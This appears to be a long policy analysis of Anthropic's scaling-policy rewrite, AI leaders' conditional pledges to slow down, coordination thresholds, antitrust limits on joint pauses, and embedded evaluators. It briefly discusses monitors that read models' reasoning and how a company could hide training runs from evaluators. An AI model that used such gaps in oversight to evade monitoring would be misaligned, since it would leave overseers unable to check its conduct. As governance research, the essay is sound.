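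Anthropic addresses the gap in one sentence, writing that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the scenarios don't cover. It added the point in version 3.1, in April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, and said the change was meant to make clear that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. This wording doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing, and nobody outside the company could show that it had failed to strongly consider doing so.

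The policy's reporting rules are firmer. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Suppose it concludes that AI systems like its own are creating a high absolute risk across the industry, but goes ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low. The report must then cover:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors,
- how that comparison affected the decision,
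- what good it expects to come from continuing, and
- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

If marginal risk plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. This is close to the candour METR asked for in 2023 from a developer that continues because others won't stop.

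In the most likely case, Anthropic has promised its existing safeguards and an explanation. It could make the sentence about pausing checkable by also promising to say whether it considered a pause, how long a pause it considered, and why it decided against one, which would do very little harm to its business.

It is uncertain what Anthropic's leaders would decide. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also wants development to slow down, and in November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Appendix A does not seem to have required that delay, so the company is willing to do somewhat more than it has promised.

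### What versions 1 and 2 promised

The earlier versions are very different. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risk below acceptable levels. This promise is about absolute risk and doesn't mention competitors.

Williams and Freund trace the escape clause through the versions of Anthropic's policy. Version 1, from September 2023, let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe through recklessness. Version 2, from October 2024, widened the exception to cover any case where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic would also put serious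 effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle. They see the main change as the starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if others did less. Now it begins with weaker ones and raises them if others do more or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches can lead to much the same safeguards when Anthropic knows what its rivals are doing, and they differ most when it doesn't. The table omits the case in which Anthropic is clearly ahead.

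| What Anthropic knows about close rivals | Under version 2 | Under version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All have strong safeguards | Strong safeguards | Safeguards that match theirs |
| At least one has weak safeguards | Strong safeguards, unless Anthropic uses the clause | The company's own plan |
| It can't tell | Strong safeguards | The company's own plan |

The last row matters a lot because developers know so little about each other's internal safeguards. The default when a developer lacks this information used to be caution, at least on paper, but is now to carry on. Anyone drafting a conditional commitment has to choose between these defaults, and can easily do so without noticing.

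The rewrite left every existing safeguard in place, as Williams and Freund point out, but it weakened some future ones. Anthropic changed SL4 security from a commitment to a recommendation. It also dropped a promise that, once a model could do the work of a junior researcher, it would write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had made the risks acceptable.

The old promise was never quite as firm as its opening sentence suggested, because Anthropic could redefine "acceptable" at short notice. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic amended a footnote so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Its main reason was that the danger at that level came mostly from large numbers of users rather than a few employees.

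### Which hopes of 2023 failed

When Anthropic published version 3.0, it also reviewed the four hopes it had held for the policy. It had hoped that the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards in time, and that other companies would adopt similar policies. It had also hoped to use each threshold as an occasion to show its evidence and persuade companies and governments to act. Finally, it had hoped that by the time AI reached the highest thresholds, the world would see the danger clearly enough for governments to help with safeguards that no company could manage alone.

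Anthropic thinks the first two largely came true. Its staff built better classifiers because the policy required them, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months. The second claim deserves some caution because the British government was asking all the leading companies for their safety policies that same autumn, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written frameworks anyway. Similar frameworks also aren't necessarily equally strict, as the adjustment clauses show.

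Thresholds did not create agreement as hoped. Anthropic had expected that a model would clearly be either below a threshold or above it. By early 2026, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but being unable to rule out a high risk was a weak argument for making every other developer do the same.

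Governments also disappointed Anthropic. It credits California, New York and the EU with requiring frameworks, but writes that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic had been counting on government help to reach its highest levels of security, which it now thinks may be impossible without collective action. It could have defined those levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but says it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of its own policy.

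In the terms of Assumption-Based Planning, the 2023 policy had two load-bearing assumptions about others: that evidence from a threshold would prompt them to act, and that governments would be ready in time. The thresholds were also meant to serve as signposts, but they proved hard to interpret. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this review, since few developers have reviewed their own assumptions in public. The review would have been more useful in 2023, when readers could have compared the policy's opening promise with the assumptions it depended on.

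### The dispute over the rewrite

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends it mainly as fixing a design flaw. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to protect the model against state-backed attackers. He saw no way to do that in the time available except by pausing, perhaps for years. People at the company therefore had a reason to conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund accept that this incentive could have misled the public about the risk.

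Critics can answer that crossing a threshold was meant to burden the company, because otherwise it would have little reason to prepare. Karnofsky replies that the requirements no longer motivated preparation because they were so far out of reach. Staff could either gamble on projects that were unlikely to succeed or make gradual improvements and hope that the threshold was still a long way off.

The November 2026 filing is a first test of Karnofsky's argument. Anthropic declared the automated-research threshold met based on forecasts, before its current models had clearly met it. Karnofsky's argument would predict this behavior from a company that no longer has to stop. But this is only one case, and the declaration appeared in a prospectus, where investors can sue over bad news that a company leaves out. Zinner found no separate announcement.

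The angriest critics say that Anthropic withdrew a promise. They say that its employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding, and that people had made career decisions partly because of it. They had expected Anthropic to revise its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the condition under which it would stop. They add that Anthropic could have plainly said so if the commitment had always depended on other companies.

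Karnofsky responds that the company could always change the policy and that the clause about competitors was public. He never considered a voluntary pause one of the policy's main goals, which were to push companies to prepare, to test ideas for regulation and to build agreement about the risks. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression of a stronger commitment. He also asks for more specific evidence of who promised what, and who relied on it.

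The critics seem right about how Anthropic presented its policy, and Karnofsky seems right about the text. Anthropic put its commitment in the policy's opening sentence and the exception in a footnote, and Williams and Freund agree that it failed to correct the impression this left. A drafter can avoid the problem by putting the exception in the same sentence as the commitment.

Williams and Freund were fairly negative about the rewrite at first but came to support it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pledge, actually paused, and fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and later used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its marginal risk was small. Or it could openly drop the pledge and add new forms of transparency, which is the option they prefer.

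This leaves out the option implied by the critics' complaint, which is to keep strong safeguards as the default and state the exception prominently, with a test for when it applies. The temptation to understate marginal risk also remains under version 3, because Anthropic can still use marginal risk to justify going ahead, though it must now explain that decision to its board, the Trust and the public.

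Williams and Freund also disagree with Karnofsky about what a pause would have achieved. They think it would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted collective action, and that a Risk Report that calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies deployment won't get the same reaction. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused while the evidence was ambiguous would probably seem to be crying wolf, though he doesn't rule out that a lone pause could one day be the best way to warn of danger. What a pause would achieve depends on how good the evidence is at the time, which is a reason to keep the option but gives little guidance on when to use it.

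Critics also object that Anthropic treats political will as something it can't influence. They argue that if competition is forcing the company to give up safeguards it believes in, it should tell the public so as loudly as it can. Williams and Freund make the same point more mildly, saying that Anthropic's efforts to get stronger regulation lag behind what its own logic suggests. Karnofsky answers that there has been far less appetite for slowing AI than he had hoped, and that detailed reports on risk help build the case.

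Anthropic has since done more, and in November Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and limit the speed of AI development. But the company had also shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed both the draft and the rewritten policy among his reasons to doubt the company. Amodei countered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, such as supporting California's SB 53 and delaying its Mythos model.

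Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic would be judging its own performance. They suggested some promises that are easy to keep and depend on nobody else, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's safety goals. There has been some progress on outside review. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to demand an external review of any Risk Report, and METR reviewed the August report using an unredacted copy.

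Anthropic could still redact non-public information from what METR published. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He promised a report within weeks on where the company stands against its policy. That report would be a good place to state whether Anthropic thinks any of the three scenarios now applies.

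## Conditional pledges by company leaders to slow down together

Anthropic's three conditional promises are part of a formal policy. The leaders of AI companies have also said in essays, interviews and posts that they would slow down, or would like to, if others did the same. Most of these statements are weaker commitments than they seem.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The oldest pledge is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

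The clause specifies a definite action and puts a number on the trigger. But OpenAI would decide which projects were value-aligned and how likely they were to succeed, and it could always conclude that it was ahead. One advantage of the clause is that it doesn't require the other project to do anything in return. If two rivals both had such a clause and agreed on who was ahead, the one behind would have to stop without waiting for the other to act first.

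OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) lists the Charter's promise to step aside among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. The promise probably no longer has any force. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles drop it, but the Charter was still on the company's website in June. A rival can't tell which document applies, so it shouldn't rely on the promise.

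Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, hinted at a reason for the change in a blog post that same month. He compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wanted nobody to have the ring. Helping the leading project finish first is hard to reconcile with that goal, because the leader would then have one fewer serious competitor.

### What leaders offered in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. He said he thought so. On a panel there with Hassabis, Dario Amodei said that slowing down was hard because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology. He said that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that they could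 work it out.

Hassabis was answering a hypothetical question with a very demanding condition, and he spoke of advocating a pause, which is not quite the same as pausing. Amodei named a counterpart, but "work it out" could mean almost anything.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a more careful statement from a market-leading developer, probably Anthropic. The company wrote, "We expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", on condition that its rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. Lawfare's contributor generously takes this to mean that the company is prepared to halt its most lucrative work. But "We expect that we would" is a prediction about the company's own behaviour, and the company could fulfil it by slowing down slightly.

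Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on 6 September that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns across the industry "to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.

Six days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan. He thought calls to slow down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. But he now believed that an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk.

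His first step is embedded evaluators, who would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what others did. In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

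Only the first step is a promise. Amodei's outline of the second describes what the companies should do together, but not what Anthropic will do if, for example, OpenAI and Google DeepMind accept a limit.

The replies varied. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

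Altman's reply is the only one of the three that someone could check later. OpenAI has since announced "at least some form of embedded evaluators", as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes it in *AI #197*. The exchange worked because Amodei asked for something specific that Anthropic was already committed to doing.

### Common limits based on perplexity

On 22 November, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) supplied a possible measure for the second step. It proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text. Pachocki reports perplexity as a logarithm, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 37 percent, and GPT-4 about 40 percent. Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities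 at scores of 0.68 to 0.7, which would be a probability of roughly 50 percent.

He wants developers to commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's step-by-step reasoning. He considers this urgent because he thinks AI could start producing many fundamental advances in training as early as 2027, faster than monitoring would improve.

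The proposal lacks the numbers it most needs, because Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect (The Straits Times, *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*). He also acknowledged weaknesses in using perplexity as the measure, including that developers test their models on different data and that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity (Mint, *Explained*).

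That second weakness is serious. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. If the scores are right, a limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. Any workable limit will depend heavily on the "other measurements", which Pachocki did not specify.

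Comparing companies is even harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. In an invented example, two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total score of 104. The first splits the passage into 130 tokens and scores 0.80 per token, while the second splits it into 150 and scores 0.69. If developers had to stop below 0.7, only the second would have to stop. Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

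Altman endorsed the proposal and hoped the field would agree to common limits. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) found no signed agreement and no public answer from other laboratories by 23 November. A week later, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores. He added that Anthropic had said it preferred tests of what models can do, but had not named a specific test. Companies that want a limit can still fail to agree on one if each would measure it differently.

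On 30 November, OpenAI went further and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It proposed two standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

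In the same statement, OpenAI admitted that it didn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Few developers have acknowledged a dependence so plainly, and OpenAI added that its pause in September came at a "real competitive cost". But it didn't say which rivals it meant, what it would need to know about them, or what it would do differently if it knew. OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over the future. That promise doesn't depend on anyone else, but OpenAI gave no test for when control is at stake, so nobody could show that it had broken the promise.

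### Telling a pledge from an expression of support

Any of these statements is a pledge only if the speaker could do something that would break it. Musk did not make a pledge by agreeing with Amodei, because Musk could train models at full speed for years and still think Amodei was right.

| Statement | Named counterpart | Measurable condition | Promised action | Duration | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
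| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | No, any safety-conscious project | Partly, better-than-even odds of AGI in two years | Stop competing and assist | Not stated | Pledge, of doubtful force |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | No, every company and country | No | Advocate a pause | Not stated | Support |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Yes, Hassabis | Partly, no chip sales to adversaries | "Work it out" | Not stated | Support |
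| Leading developer, probably Anthropic | No, others near the frontier | Partly, they verifiably slow down | Slow down or pause | "Temporarily" | Forecast |
| Amodei's first step, September 2026 | None needed | None needed | Admit embedded evaluators | Ongoing | Unilateral commitment |
| Amodei's second step, September 2026 | No, companies in democracies | No | None by Anthropic alone | Not stated | Proposal |
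| Altman, September 2026 | Yes, Anthropic | Yes, and already met | Match the evaluators | Not stated | Pledge |
| Musk, September 2026 | No | No | None | None | Support |
| Pachocki, 22 November 2026 | No, "developers" | A measure but no level | Not cross a limit | Until a monitoring milestone | Proposal |
| OpenAI, 30 November 2026 | No | No | Keep to rising limits | Until safeguards are adequate | Proposal |

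No company leader in the table has promised to slow down by a stated amount if a named rival does the same. Altman's pledge comes closest to a complete conditional pledge, but it concerns outside evaluators. It is still useful because evaluators could later check whether companies keep a promise to slow down.

### How everyone can mean it and nobody move

Even precise pledges can fail to produce a pause. Suppose each of five developers will pause once a certain number of the others (its threshold) have paused, and will stay paused only while that many remain paused.

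If five developers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first pauses whatever the others do. The second needs one other developer to pause, so it pauses next. The third then has the two it needs, and so on until all five have paused.

If the first developer's threshold is 1 instead of 0, the thresholds are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and no developer pauses, because each is waiting for at least one other. But if all five were already paused, each would see four others paused and have no reason to resume. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and which one happens depends on where the developers start. In both cases, all five chief executives would honestly tell an interviewer that they would pause if enough others did.

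| Thresholds | If nobody has paused yet | If all five have paused |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | All five end up pausing | They stay paused |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 | Nobody pauses | They stay paused |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | One pauses alone | They stay paused |

In the last row, one developer pauses first and nobody follows, because none of the other four will pause with only one other developer. All four would willingly take part in a joint pause, but an observer might conclude that they were never serious. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made the same point about riots in 1978, arguing that a small difference in one person's threshold can determine whether a crowd riots or one person breaks a window.

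Pauses can also collapse. Suppose all five developers in the first row have paused, and the one with a threshold of 0 resumes development. The developer that needed four others to pause now has three, so it resumes. The one that needed three now has two and resumes too, and soon nobody is pausing. If the developer with a threshold of 4 had resumed first instead, the other four would have stayed paused.

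Amodei has argued that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Under conditional pledges, one company ending its pause could also lead the rest of the industry to end theirs. A drafter can make this less likely by adding a grace period, in which each developer promises to stay paused for 60 days after another leaves, so that the others have some time to get it to rejoin.

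Most of the leaders' real thresholds for joining a pause are unknown, and the ones they have hinted at are high. Taken literally, Hassabis's condition was that everybody else pauses. If all five developers set that condition, they would have to start pausing at the same time, and any one of them could end the pause by leaving.

### Who moves first

The simplest solution is for one developer to go first for a short, fixed time. With thresholds of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first developer could announce a one-month pause that it will extend if at least one other developer joins. That meets the second developer's condition. Once the second developer pauses, the first developer's condition is met too, and the rest can follow in turn. If nobody joins, the first developer has lost a month, which is far less than it would risk with an open-ended pause. This doesn't help if every other developer needs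 two others to pause, as in the last row of the table.

Companies can also make their commitments take effect at the same moment, as in many treaties. The Paris Agreement came into force only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55 percent of the world's emissions, had joined, so the first country to ratify it wasn't bound alone. A developer could write: "If Company B or Company C signs this same promise by 1 March 2027, then from 1 April to 30 September we will start no training run larger than our largest so far." Signatures trigger this pledge, and a company that signs gives up very little until another company signs too.

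A joint pause may need only a few signatures to begin. In the second row, the two developers with thresholds of 1 could sign together first, and the other three would then join one at a time. Before trying to bring in the whole industry, a drafter should therefore look for the smallest group whose members would all be willing to pause with only each other.

Developers that don't want to reveal their thresholds could give them privately to a third party, which would work out the largest group whose conditions are all met and announce only that group. For each row of the table, the group includes all five developers. This process would also be a weak test of the leaders' sincerity, because a chief executive who has said publicly that the company would slow down if others did has few good reasons not to submit a threshold. Disagreement about the definition of "slow down" would be one such reason.

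Slowing down at the same time solves the problem of a stag hunt, where each company would slow down if it were sure the others would too. It doesn't stop a company that would rather cheat, and the companies would also have to find out whether competition law allows such an agreement.

A developer can combine the two solutions by stating what it will do alone and how much more it will do if others join, as the EU did with its climate targets. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try waiting 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research on future models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic could add an intermediate pledge, such as waiting 60 days once two named rivals agree to do the same. Readers would then know how much of the difference between Anthropic's planned wait and Amodei's proposal is due to competition.

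### Self-interest and self-regulation

A company near the front has a reason to favour common limits, since they might keep it there. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and he acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that favour it. The choice of measure can also favour one company over another. For example, OpenAI proposed perplexity per token as a measure, and a crude limit on it would stop Anthropic before OpenAI.

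The pledges may still have value because, as in the stag hunt, a promise that serves the company's own interest is easier to believe than one that goes against it. The terms deserve more suspicion. An assessor can ask which developer a proposed limit would stop first, and whether the proposer has given anything up. OpenAI gave something up when it published its scores, since they show competitors where it stands. It would be more convincing if it also accepted a measure that a competitor had chosen.

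Anthropic justifies building frontier AI partly by what it calls a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which makes others race there too. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the example it sets doesn't justify the racing it causes. He adds that a company in second place can also set a good example.

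Amodei's defence is that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. He also says that when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice.

The race to the top is probably a real effect, but it should work best for practices that are easy to copy. Slowing down is harder to spread this way because a rival gains customers by not copying it. The events of autumn 2026 fit this so far. OpenAI matched Anthropic on evaluators within months, but its September pause came after failures in its own systems and was not part of an exchange with anyone. The race to the top therefore gives some reason to expect competitors to become more open, but little reason to expect them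 to show restraint.

A conditional pledge, like any written dependence on others, can also become an excuse for not slowing down. A signing deadline makes that excuse harder to use, because everyone can see who signed after it passes.

Many critics think companies shouldn't set these limits at all. Amodei largely agrees, and warned in his November essay that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligence, responded to the essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2026, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*).

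A voluntary limit can start sooner than a law and can show lawmakers whether it works. This argument for pledges fails if companies then use them to argue that no law is needed. A developer can guard against this by pledging to keep the limit until a law at least as strict takes effect, and not to cite the pledge as a reason to oppose one.

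## Checking that joint restraint is lawful and verifiable

Company A's plan in the earlier example needs two rivals to join a six-month limit on training. Even if both chief executives want to sign, their lawyers may advise against it, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less. If they do sign, each company must be able to tell whether the others are complying.

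### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal "per se", meaning that courts condemn them without considering their effects or the reasons for them. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harm to it.

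The law firm Holland & Knight warned in October 2026 that a court could see a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, because competitors would be agreeing to limit how much they produce, how good it is or how fast they make it. If the agreement only slowed them down, a safety argument probably wouldn't make it lawful. Courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with, which might help a pacing agreement.

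The rule of reason may also permit less joint restraint than developers hope. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that it had to ban engineers from competing on price because cheap bids would lead to unsafe work. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case to question whether other kinds of benefit can offset harm to competition. If they can't, developers would have to show that joint caution is good for competition, for example because customers get better products, and it might not be enough to show that it prevents a catastrophe.

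*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) compares four versions of a coordinated pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In their scheme, a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers then pause work on similar models.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. If the companies sign a contract to pause, the risk is considerable. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would tell them all to pause when anyone's model failed. One company's failure would still restrict another's output, but Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would give the companies a plausible argument for the rule of reason. If a law requires the pause, companies don't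 violate antitrust law by obeying it.

Company A's limit is a contract to pause, so it falls in the risky group, as do pledges that take effect once a rival signs the same promise. A public offer to slow down if a named rival does is harder to classify. Companies don't break the law merely by watching each other and behaving alike, but an offer that a rival publicly accepts looks a lot like an agreement. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a safer project and start assisting it has a similar problem. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but could hardly assist the other project without that project's consent.

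### What protection a company can get

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lowers the legal risk for competitors that do research together and for organisations that write technical standards. Courts must judge these activities under the rule of reason. Participants that notify the government pay only actual damages if they lose a lawsuit, instead of the usual triple damages.

Holland & Knight calls this protection "partial". The Act does not cover an agreement that restricts the members' other research, unless the restriction protects the venture's confidential information. Three developers could set up a joint laboratory to study deceptive models, but the Act would not protect a side agreement to stop training larger models in the meantime.

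A company can also describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The department answers in a business review letter, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives similar advisory opinions. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's Antitrust Division, said in September that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

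A favourable letter would make a lawsuit by the department unlikely, but it wouldn't stop a state attorney general, a customer or a smaller competitor from suing. A court might find the letter persuasive but wouldn't have to follow it. Replies can also be slow, so a developer that needs signatures by March should apply well before then. One of the Chamber's experts asked for "prompt (!)" responses.

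Only Congress could create a statutory safe harbour, which would define conduct that the antitrust laws do not reach. Unlike a letter, it could bind courts and stop private lawsuits. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, suspects that regulation combined with an exemption would keep out smaller competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance, and one noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

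Two narrower efforts were under way in Congress by September. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that Senators Banks and Schiff had backed a bill to exempt AI labs that share information about threats. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had also tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the defence bill. Neither appears to have become law by late November. As Mills describes it, the Banks–Schiff bill would mostly protect conduct that officials already consider lawful. The Justice Department was considering new guidance in September but doesn't seem to have issued any, and on 17 November the Chamber's experts were still saying they would like to see it.

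### Which kinds of cooperation are safest

The ranking below is a rough guide to US antitrust risk, and the details of an agreement could move it up or down.

| What the companies do | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each slows down by its own decision | Very low | There is no agreement |
| They share safety findings, such as incidents and vulnerabilities | Low | A 2014 government statement accepts this for cyber threats, if companies leave out prices, output and strategy |
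| They adopt a common safety standard | Moderate | Courts would usually apply the rule of reason, but the standard could delay products or shut out small rivals |
| They let a shared auditor trigger pauses for all of them | High | One company's failed test restricts another's output |
| They agree on a pace or a joint pause | Highest | A court may treat it as illegal per se |

The wording of a standard can make it more or less like an agreement on pace. "No model above this level without monitoring that passes this test" allows each company to move on as soon as its monitoring passes, while "No model above this level before October" sets the pace directly. Pachocki's "common limits" could be closer to either, depending on whether a company can reach the required milestone through its own work.

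If the plan can work with a safety condition instead of a date, the drafter should therefore use the condition. But a condition doesn't guarantee any extra time. If Company B passes the monitoring test in a week, it can carry on as before, and Company A won't get its six months.

EU law is not obviously more lenient. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union specifically prohibits agreements that limit production or technical development. Companies can defend such an agreement if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many joint research projects, but generally not ones in which the companies also agree to limit their output. The European Commission doesn't appear to have issued guidance on pacing, and US government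 approval wouldn't bind it.

### What embedded evaluators can and cannot see

Each company can admit embedded evaluators without an agreement with its rivals, so this method raises few antitrust problems. The evaluators can observe training in progress and talk to staff.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also come too late for models already in internal use, and they reveal little about the company's monitoring or how it responds to warnings. These gaps matter for a joint limit because a company that wanted to cheat would probably use its new model only internally for as long as possible.

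Evaluators may still miss a breach because there are too few of them. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who said that six people cannot audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents.

Suppose a company starts ten large training runs, one of which breaks the limit, and the evaluators have time to examine three at random. They have a 30 percent chance of finding the breach. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a company gained 1 by cheating on a cautious rival, so at those odds the penalty would have to be more than about 3.3 to deter it. If the company left the forbidden run off the list it gave the evaluators, they couldn't find it this way. They would do better to start from the company's total computing use and ask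 it to account for every large share.

### What happened inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools that its own risk teams use, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Others, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

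METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that an evaluator can learn a great deal but may be able to pass on little of it. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. A rival deciding whether to slow down would want to know this.

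But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information from this assessment was much broader than the exceptions reported in October. METR may have agreed to those terms before the new arrangement began. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence.

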